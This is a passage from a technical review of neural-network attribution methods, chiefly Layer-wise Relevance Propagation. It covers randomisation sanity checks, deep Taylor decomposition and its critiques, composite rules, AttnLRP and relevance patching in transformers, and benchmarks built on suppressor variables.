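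DeepLIFT's maps do not converge in this way because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, leaving a separate chain for each, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail for another reason. Their ReLU step means that the backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues instead cite Nie and colleagues' account of image reconstruction.

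Some researchers had already noticed that the maps for different classes looked alike, and proposed remedies. One remedy subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues object that this doesn't remove the convergence, since it takes the difference of two nearly identical maps. Another remedy, covered in the next section, uses different rules in different layers.

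### Why digits did not reveal it

The difference between classes shrinks with every layer, so a shallow network keeps more of it. The digit networks of Bach and colleagues had four layers of weights. At the rate in the example above, a sixteenth of the difference would remain after four layers, but less than 0.02 per cent would remain after 16, which would be too little to see in a picture.

But depth is probably not the main reason, because the median cosine for the z-plus rule was already above 0.999999 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Sixt and colleagues point to the data instead. An MNIST image contains only one digit, so a map that marks the digit looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images also mostly show a single kind of object, and when nobody knows what the correct map looks like, it is easy to blame a strange map on the network rather than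 on the explanation method.

The choice of rule also helped to hide the problem. Bach and colleagues compared maps of one digit for all ten classes, which is a good way to detect it, but they used the basic rule, which doesn't have the problem.

The convergence may not matter much for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used the z-plus rule to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Low-level features of the tissue are evidence for the disease and little in the scan is evidence against it, so a map of those features may be good enough.

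### Objections to randomising from the top

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using weight randomisation to rank methods. Several of them had co-written the original LRP paper. They start by pointing out that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on weight randomisation tests, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on tests that replace important image regions with blurred copies.

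Their first explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is:

```
SSIM = (2·μ_A·μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1)
       · (2·σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)
```

If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and the second fraction is close to 0, because C2 is a small constant. In their calibration, Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.00023 between two masks of Gaussian noise. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of gradient saliency's good result may come from this resemblance.

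The second explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no top layers, trained or random, can respond to it, so a faithful map has to give the grass a low value in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16, features such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps.

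Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. If the total contribution of the large activations is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the small ones have only about a 3% chance of outweighing it. Regions with strong activations therefore usually dominate the map both before and after randomisation.

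Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In the residual network ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried most of the signal past that layer. The LRP maps barely changed, which is correct if the output barely changed.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But they don't explain the cat and dog result, where the z-plus rule gave the same map for two different scores from an intact network. The conflict with the region tests is also weaker than it looks, because a map can do well on those tests, as deconvolution's maps did, even if it would look the same for every class.

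### What a pass and a failure establish

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the explanation, not to compare two methods that both pass.

A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and random noise would also pass. Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete by using the gradients of all the class scores to set some pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The paper suggests only that the change may improve the maps.

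A failure is more informative if the network's output changed and the correct map should have changed with it. The map then can't explain what the randomised layers contributed, though it may still show which features the lower layers detect.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that MNIST often breaks the second condition. A random network may represent the image well enough for its map to highlight the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. The two maps would then agree even if the method had no fault.

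They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differs from the whole object. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to classify only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation and gradient saliency both marked the relevant object in the examples and gave different maps for a random network.

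This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network learned, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2018 results. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and the networks they compared could differ in every layer, so the lower layers may have learned to suppress the irrelevant object. They didn't test whether the map changes when only the last layer changes, or when the same network's output is explained for a different class, which are the cases where the method fails.

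### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic idea but changes the measurement. Its first version of the test reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods then look clearly worse, while the z-plus rule and guided backpropagation hardly change. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for part of the gap but not most of it.

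The second version does without a comparison of two maps. It sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

```
score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained
```

If 90% of the values fall into one of two bins for the trained network, the entropy is 0.325. If the values split evenly between the bins for the random network, the entropy is 0.693, and the score is 1.13. A positive score counts in the method's favour, on the reasoning that a random network's output is less certain and its explanation should be less orderly.

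Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods, using two networks for ImageNet and one each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best, and the ranking varied between tasks, so it is again risky to choose a method by its result on digits.

Randomising from the bottom, or randomising everything, changes the early layers, and even a fully converged z-plus map depends on those. Both revisions lose some of the original test's usefulness because neither isolates the last layer, where Sixt and colleagues found the clearest failure. Comparing the unmodified network's maps for two classes is a simpler way to check for that failure.

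Researchers are still discussing what explains the failures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories describe known behaviour but do not predict anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision, rather than scoring the inputs. If so, similar maps for a cat and a dog could accurately describe the information used for both the cat and dog scores, but they would not show why the network preferred one to the other.

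## How the relevance rules are justified and chosen

Conservation allows many ways to divide a class score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two extreme examples. One heat map divides the score equally among all the pixels, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Both add up to the score and contain no negative values, but neither shows where in the image the evidence is.

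"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" (December 2015) proposed a way to derive relevance rules from Taylor expansions. Its five authors had all co-written the first LRP paper, and they admitted that the rules in that paper were mainly heuristic.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

One can explain a class score by a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, an image for which the score is 0:

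```
f(x) ≈ Σ_p  ∂f/∂x_p (at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)
```

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. A good root point resembles the original image but lacks the object. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building, using the same photograph with the building blurred as the root point. The trees and the sky are the same in both, so they get no relevance. For a deep network, however, searching for such an image is slow and may fail.

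Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this search with a separate, much easier one for each neuron. Take a ReLU neuron j whose relevance equals its activation:

```
R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j)
```

The search starts from the actual inputs a and moves in some direction v until the neuron's total reaches 0. This gives the root point ã, and an expansion around ã gives the message to each input:

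```
ã = a − t·v,    where  t = R_j / Σ_i v_i · w_ij

R_{i←j} = w_ij · (a_i − ã_i) = ( v_i · w_ij / Σ_k v_k · w_kj ) · R_j
```

The direction v therefore determines the rule. For the z-plus rule, v_i equals a_i if the weight w_ij is positive and 0 otherwise, so the search lowers only the inputs that increase the neuron's activation. The product v_i · w_ij is then the positive contribution z_ij⁺, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its positive contribution.

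Inputs from a ReLU layer can't be negative, and this search never makes them negative. If it lowers all the supporting inputs to 0, only negative contributions and the bias remain. If the bias is not positive, the total is then at most 0, so the search must have reached a root point by then.

Other directions give other rules. In the small network, h2 has weights of −1 and 3, and pixels (2, 1) give it an activation of 1:

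| Rule | Direction of search | Root point | Shares of (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 3) |
| z-plus | (0, 1) | (2, 0.67) | (0, 1) |
| w² | (−1, 3) | (2.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| z^B, for pixels between 0 and 3 | (−1, 1) | (2.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) |

The w² rule uses the nearest root point and suits inputs that can take any value. The z^B rule is for pixels, which have minimum and maximum possible values. Each of the four rows adds up to the activation of 1.

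### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of the z-plus rule for a whole network depends on several assumptions:

- The class score is never negative, and no pixel counts as evidence against the class.
- No neuron has a positive bias.
- The inputs to every layer that uses the rule are zero or positive.
- The relevance of a hidden neuron is its activation multiplied by a positive constant.

The last assumption is that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, which lets the same rule work at every layer. If the layer above only adds up the activations, a neuron's relevance equals its activation, but in a deeper network it also depends on other neurons. Montavon and colleagues show that if the layer above uses the z-plus rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor. They argue that this factor changes little with the activations and treat it as constant.

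This is only approximately true. In the small network, the z-plus rule gives h1 a relevance of 5, which is 1.67 times its activation of 3. If x2 falls from 1 to 0, the activation drops to 2 and the relevance to 4, so the factor rises to 2.

The assumption about negative evidence also limits what a map can show. Bach and colleagues had used LRP to show that a stroke can count against a digit class, but a map without negative values cannot do this.

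### Demonstrations on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues first tested their method on pairs of MNIST digits. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, with an output of 100 if the target was present and 0 if it was not. They kept all the biases at or below zero during training, as the theory requires. They then measured the average difference between the network's output and the sum of the pixel relevances:

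| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor expansion of the whole network | 24.5 | 14.7 |
| Deep Taylor with a trained model of relevance | – | 6.0 |
| Deep Taylor without extra training | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The trained model is an additional small network that predicts a neuron's relevance without treating the factor above as constant. The zeros in the last row follow from the algebra of the rules, so they confirm only that the program worked, since a map that gave the whole score to the first pixel would also get 0.0.

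The positions of the two digits provide a more useful check. In the deep Taylor maps, most of the relevance fell on the target rather than on the distractor, but this was also true of the sensitivity analysis maps. Montavon and colleagues preferred the deep Taylor maps because they judged by eye that these covered the digit more completely.

Montavon and colleagues also applied the method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two networks for ILSVRC, using photographs from the web. The maps marked a shark's dorsal fin and a motorbike's wheels, but on a picture of a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to the background. These networks did not meet all the theory's conditions. Some biases were positive, so the researchers let those biases absorb relevance. They also skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass.

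The maps for the two networks looked very similar, which Montavon and colleagues considered a strength. Later work found that z-plus maps barely depend on the upper layers, so the similarity may have a less favourable explanation. Two networks with similar lower layers could give similar maps even if they classify images differently.

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier LRP rules gave sharper maps and tended to assign very little evidence to irrelevant parts of the image. Deep Taylor decomposition had the advantage of giving similar results on every network without adjustment, while the best settings for the earlier rules varied between networks.

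### The freedom to choose root points

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory puts too few limits on the root points to justify the z-plus rule.

Sixt and Landgraf's argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear only within a region where no unit switches on or off. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point is in the same region as the input, but elsewhere the gradient may be completely different. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has a negative bias and outputs 2 at x = 3. At x = 0, both its output and its slope are 0, so an expansion around that point gives x a relevance of 0 instead of 2. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going through the network layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which root points are valid.

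They then note that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly within that region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the image and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input, although Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient.

If the root points move with the input, the result can be almost anything. Suppose a neuron has an activation a = 2 and a root point r = 1, and its relevance is a − r. To pass this relevance further down, the method needs its derivative with respect to a, which depends on how r changes:

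| Root point as a function of a | Root point at a = 2 | Derivative of a − r |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = a/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r = 3a − 5 | 1 | −2 |

All three functions give the same root point for this input, but they assign different amounts of relevance to the layer below, some with opposite signs. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify almost any explanation. In practice, the training-free version avoids this derivative by treating the factor as constant, which is valid only if the root points stay in the right region.

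One test of the rules' root points used a network with three layers of ten ReLU units, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, it compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points to check whether they lay in the same linear region. None of the four rules tested kept all its root points in the same region as the input. Some root points had the same network output as the input, so the difference between the input and those points could not explain the output.

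One small untrained network can disprove a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how much the error matters in a trained network. The z-plus rule could still work well despite its faulty derivation. The criticism mainly removes one reason to trust the rule, so tests have to provide the evidence for it.

Sixt and Landgraf also responded to a defence of the z-plus rule by Arras, Osman and Samek, the last of whom had helped develop LRP. The three had found that the rule marked the right objects when a network answered questions about artificial scenes, and suggested that the loss of class information might matter mainly in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed when the question changed, but showed no visible change when Sixt and Landgraf explained a wrong answer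 to the same question. Their explanation is that the question affects the network's internal representation before the final layers, so a map can mark the right object without depending on the answer.

### Different rules for different layers

Researchers who used LRP on larger networks combined several rules, partly because the old rules did not fit new types of layer. CaffeNet, for example, has local renormalisation layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of its neighbours. A strongly active neighbour therefore lowers a neuron's output even though no weight connects them. In 2016 Binder, Montavon and colleagues proposed a rule for these layers based on a Taylor expansion of the normalisation.

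The other reason was that no single rule worked well throughout a deep network. The basic rule has the noise of the gradient, while the z-plus rule gives nearly the same map for every class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the combination that had become common, which they call the composite strategy:

| Part of the network | Rule |
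|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Epsilon rule with a small epsilon, or the basic rule |
| Convolutional layers | Alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or 2 |
| First layer, or first few layers | Flat rule or z^B rule |

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values. Using it in more layers gives a coarser map.

In the small network, we can use the basic rule at the output and the z-plus rule at the hidden layer. The hidden units get (6, −1, 0), and the pixels get (4, 1). For the second class from the previous section, with score weights (1, 2, 0), the pixels get (2, 3). The angle between the two maps is 42°, compared with 30° for the z-plus rule alone and 115° for the basic rule alone, so the combination keeps somewhat more of the difference between the classes than the z-plus rule does.

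Sixt and Landgraf agree that the composite strategy makes the maps depend on the class, but they point out that the z-plus rule still produces a fixed pattern within the convolutional layers. If the last of these layers has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, the class determines only how strongly each of the 64 positions contributes to the map, and any finer detail is the same for every class.

### Measuring whether the relevance is on the object

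Until 2019 the evidence for the composite strategy was that its maps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object:

```
μ   = (positive relevance inside the box) / (all positive relevance)
μ_w = μ · (area of the image) / (area of the box)
```

The weighted version, μ_w, gives more credit for finding small objects. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 2.4. A uniform map always has a μ_w of 1.

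They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs, many of which show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are some of the results:

| Method | VOC: μ_w | VOC: μ | ImageNet: μ_w | ImageNet: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
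| Basic rule throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| z-plus rule throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The composite strategy clearly leads on PASCAL VOC, but on ImageNet its lead is smaller and depends on the measure. Without the weighting for size, the composite with α = 1 does worse than guided backpropagation and even the z-plus rule alone. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that choosing the strategy matters more than fine-tuning its settings, but on ImageNet the gap between the two composites is larger than the gap between the weaker composite and the z-plus rule.

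The basic rule did better than the z-plus rule on PASCAL VOC and worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, and the z-plus rule's poor result on PASCAL VOC to images with several classes. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in both network and data, so they can't separate the causes. They do show that the ranking of the rules can change with the network and data set, which is a strong reason not to choose a rule by its success on digits.

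### Choosing a rule by its test score

This measure assumes that the network relies on the object inside the box. If a network recognises sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map gets a low score, and a rule that wrongly moves relevance from the grass to the sheep gets a higher one.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked the assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially when the object was small. This supports the assumption for the average image, but some classes or photographs may be exceptions, and people often make heat maps to find them.

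If researchers choose a rule because it puts relevance on objects, it is circular to use its maps as evidence that the network relies on objects. The maps could still provide independent information about other things, such as which part of a dog mattered or whether a photograph departs from the usual pattern. A map that marks the background even though the rule was chosen to favour objects may be especially worth investigating.

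The composite strategy was based partly on this score and partly on known problems with the rules. The basic rule is noisy and the z-plus rule is insensitive to the class, and each problem suggests where in the network not to use that rule. Choosing among the variants afterwards is harder to defend. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a 2019 overview by several of LRP's developers advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask which kind of explanation a person finds most understandable. That is a reasonable way to choose a display, but it selects explanations for how plausible they seem rather than how faithful they are to the network.

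### Why transformers break the rules of 2015

Most current language models are transformers, and many image models are too. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Its attention layers let tokens exchange information:

```
A = softmax( Q · Kᵀ / √d )
O = A · V
```

The network computes the queries Q, keys K and values V from the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The attention weights in the matrix A determine how much of each token's value goes into the output O.

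The 2015 rules divide a sum of activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight, but in attention the weights also depend on the input. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 and both numbers come from the input, gradient times input gives each factor a relevance of 6, so the total relevance is 12 although the output is 6.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's numbers to a standard size. A simplified version divides x1 by √(x1² + x2²), which for (3, 4) gives 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling both inputs doesn't change the output, so the terms of gradient times input must cancel:

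```
x1:  3 · 0.128    =  0.384
x2:  4 · (−0.096) = −0.384
sum:                 0
```

All the relevance disappears at this step. If we treat the divisor of 5 as a constant, x1 gets 0.6 and the relevance adds up to the output again.

Researchers applied LRP to transformers well before solving these problems. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure the contributions of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest. In 2022 Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed treating both the attention weights and the divisors as constants. This makes these steps linear, but no relevance goes through the attention weights to the queries and keys, so the result can't show why the network attended to one token and not another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*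 (2025), early implementations also left out the fully connected blocks between the attention layers.

### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also gives rules for the attention weights. Its rules start from a Taylor expansion of each operation but, unlike those of Montavon and colleagues (2015), let a bias term absorb relevance where that seems appropriate.

The softmax is one such place. With N inputs of zero, each output is 1/N and not 0, so part of the output doesn't come from the input values. If s_i is the i-th output of the softmax and R_i′ is its relevance, the rule for input i is:

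```
R_i = x_i · ( R_i′ − s_i · Σ_j R_j′ )
```

Suppose the inputs (2, 1) give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and only the first weight is relevant, with a relevance of 1. The inputs then get relevances of 0.54 and −0.27. The second is negative because raising that input would lower the first weight. The bias absorbs the remaining 0.73.

This rule has the same weakness as the basic rule on shifted MNIST pixels. Adding 1 to both inputs doesn't change the softmax outputs, but the relevances become 0.81 and −0.54.

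The method divides a matrix multiplication into simple products and a sum. A product needs no bias term because it is zero when its factors are zero. Each product's relevance is split equally between its two factors, so if 2 and 3 are multiplied to give 6, each gets 3. The Shapley–Shubik method gives the same result. However, the relevance a factor gets from equal splitting depends on how the calculation is written. The factor c gets half the relevance in (a·b)·c but a quarter in a·(b·c).

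An activation function with one input passes all its relevance to that input. Linear layers use the epsilon rule, except in image transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues found that the maps were noisy and used the gamma rule instead. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions and approaches the z-plus rule as gamma increases. The maps for language models had no visible noise, so the choice of rule still depends partly on how the maps look.

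Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on image transformers. AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass. They also used relevance to find neurons that mattered for a prediction and then changed them. For a prompt about where ice bears live, they disabled the neuron behind the answer "Arctic" and activated others to get "Desert" or "Candy Store". This is a single example, but it is better evidence than a plausible relevance map because it shows that the neurons affected the output.

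### Relevance patching in language models

Activation patching is a standard way to find which internal components of a language model produce a certain behaviour. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from a different prompt, and measure how the output changes. This measures a real effect, but a large model has so many components that testing them all takes a lot of compute.

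Attribution patching estimates the effects for all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, which is a component's relevance divided by its activation:

```
attribution patching:  (a_patch − a_original) · gradient
relevance patching:    (a_patch − a_original) · ρ,   where  R = a · ρ
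```

They tested both methods on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to predict the name of the recipient. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, and compared each method's estimates with the effects measured by activation patching. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

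| Model | Fully connected outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small.

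This is some of the best evidence for LRP because it compares LRP's estimates with measured effects, not with what a person expects to see. Neel Nanda, a co-author, had introduced attribution patching in 2022, so the group was not simply defending its own earlier method. But the correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, since multiplying them all by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

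Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule for linear layers and no special rule for attention. In a ReLU network without biases, their coefficient would equal the gradient, so the two methods would agree exactly. The improvement must therefore come from their rules for normalisation, smooth activation functions and, in some models, products of activations.

In another experiment, they looked for circuits, small groups of components that together produce a behaviour, in this case matching a verb to a singular or plural subject in Pythia-70M. The components were features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The circuits from relevance patching were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients,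 which needed ten steps of computation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that all their tasks involve predicting a single token from prompts that each have a suitable counterpart. It isn't clear how well the method would work on longer, freely written text.

### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make LRP easier to apply and continued to question its rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. Each operation passes relevance on once it has received relevance from every operation that used its output. This could remove the need to write new code for every type of network, but someone still has to choose a rule for each operation.

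The choice of relevance rules remains disputed. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that methods for transformers also assign relevance to token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of leaving out one input at a time, the same kind of comparison as occlusion on photographs.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. It multiplies each input by a modified gradient, averages the absolute values over many examples, and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. The paper thus uses relevance as a practical way to estimate sensitivity, although the developers of LRP had presented it in 2015 as answering a different question from gradients.

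## Tests against known answers and planted flaws

The most direct test of a heat map is to compare it with the right answer, which is the parts of the image the network used. These are hard to determine for a trained network, because a person looking at the image knows only which parts a person would use.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises baseball bats by the hitter and glove that often appear with them. A test that scores maps by their overlap with the bat would fail a map that faithfully highlights the hitter and glove. High accuracy on new photographs doesn't rule out that the network relies on them, because hitters and gloves often appear with bats there too.

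Researchers have therefore made data in which they control what the label depends on, or planted a flaw in a network and checked whether heat maps reveal it. Even when researchers control the data completely, people can disagree about the right answer.

### An input that only cancels noise

The disagreement is clearest in the linear example from the first section, where x1 is a signal s plus a distractor d, x2 is the distractor alone, and the score is x1 − x2. Let s be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. With s = 1 and d = 2, the basic LRP rule gives:

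```
x1 = s + d = 3       relevance  3
x2 = d     = 2       relevance −2
f  = x1 − x2 = 1
```

A classifier that saw only x2 could do no better than guess, because the distractor varies in the same way for both classes. But adding x2 to x1 lets a classifier identify the class perfectly. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

Haufe and colleagues used this kind of example in 2014 to warn against reading a linear model's weights as measures of importance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, adopt the requirement that an important input must be statistically associated with the label. By this standard, the relevance of −2 is an error.

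They also analyse a more general version, in which the noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation c. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

```
w2 / w1 = −c · σ1 / σ2
```

With c = 0.8, σ1 = 3 and σ2 = 1, the ratio is −2.4. The input that carries no information about the class by itself has a weight more than twice as large in magnitude as the one that does, so gradient saliency would rank it first.

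Pixel flipping has the same problem, if it is a problem. Suppose d has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and we remove an input by setting its weight to zero. The average squared error of x1 − x2 as an estimate of s rises from 0 to 5 if we remove x1, and to 4 if we remove x2. Wilming and colleagues therefore treat such tests as explanation methods themselves, which can't serve as a neutral check on the others.

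But the classifier does use x2. If s = −1 and d = 2, the inputs are (1, 2) and the score is −1, which is correct. Setting x2 to 0 raises the score to 1 and makes the classification wrong. A map that gives x2 a value of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know which sensors the classifier depends on. Kindermans and colleagues share Haufe's concern, but they also accepted that the basic rule validly describes what a ReLU network computes.

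Assigning zero to x2 requires information that the network and the image do not contain, because the same function x1 − x2 could have come from data in which the two inputs vary independently and the class depends on which is larger. Both inputs would then be associated with the label. Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that correctly ignored x2, by their definition, all used statistics of the training data. One of them computes each input's covariance with the score, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

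PatternAttribution, the method from *Learning how to explain neural networks*, gets a similar result by choosing a different root point. The basic rule measures the score from (0, 0). The point (2, 2), which contains the distractor without the signal, also has a score of 0:

```
from (0, 0):   x1:  1·(3 − 0) = 3     x2:  −1·(2 − 0) = −2
from (2, 2):   x1:  1·(3 − 2) = 1     x2:  −1·(2 − 2) =  0
```

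Both maps add up to 1. The basic rule compares the input with an empty one, and PatternAttribution compares it with the same noise without the signal, so most of the disagreement seems to be about which comparison people want. Someone studying a heat map of a tissue sample to learn where a disease appears wants the association with the label, and could draw a false conclusion from the value of x2.

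The z-plus rule also gives (1, 0) here, but only by luck. If d is −2, the inputs are (−1, −2), the score is still 1, and the rule gives all of it to x2.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many methods on linear data. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition were among those that failed to reject the suppressor variables. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems.

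Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- Linear: a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes, but multiplied with the background.
- Rigid: a T or an L in any position and any of four rotations.
- XOR: both shapes in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

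Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes the noise behind a tetromino resemble the noise next to it. The neighbouring pixels are then suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise behind the tetromino and cancel it. The known answer includes only tetromino pixels. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible positions, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

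Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods, including all those from 2015, to three types of classifier. The maps usually scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. No method was best overall. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that ignored the network beat nearly all the methods, perhaps because smoothed noise has few sharp edges. PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the nonlinear ones, especially when the shapes moved around.

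Differences in the strength of the tetrominoes weaken the comparison between backgrounds. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength for each task and background to reach an average accuracy of at least 80%. In the rigid task, which showed the clearest drop, the tetromino had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the fainter shape may explain part of the drop. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both backgrounds.

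The XOR task also shows a problem with the definition of importance. Each tetromino is lighter than the background in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label, and the requirement, taken literally, would make every pixel unimportant. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting pixels that determine the label by construction. But a suppressor is also useless alone and useful in combination, so the two cases differ in how the researchers made the data, and someone with a real data set usually doesn't know how the data arose.

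The benchmark is still in use. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines it with brain scans that contain artificial lesions and have more natural shapes and backgrounds.

### Questions about artificial scenes

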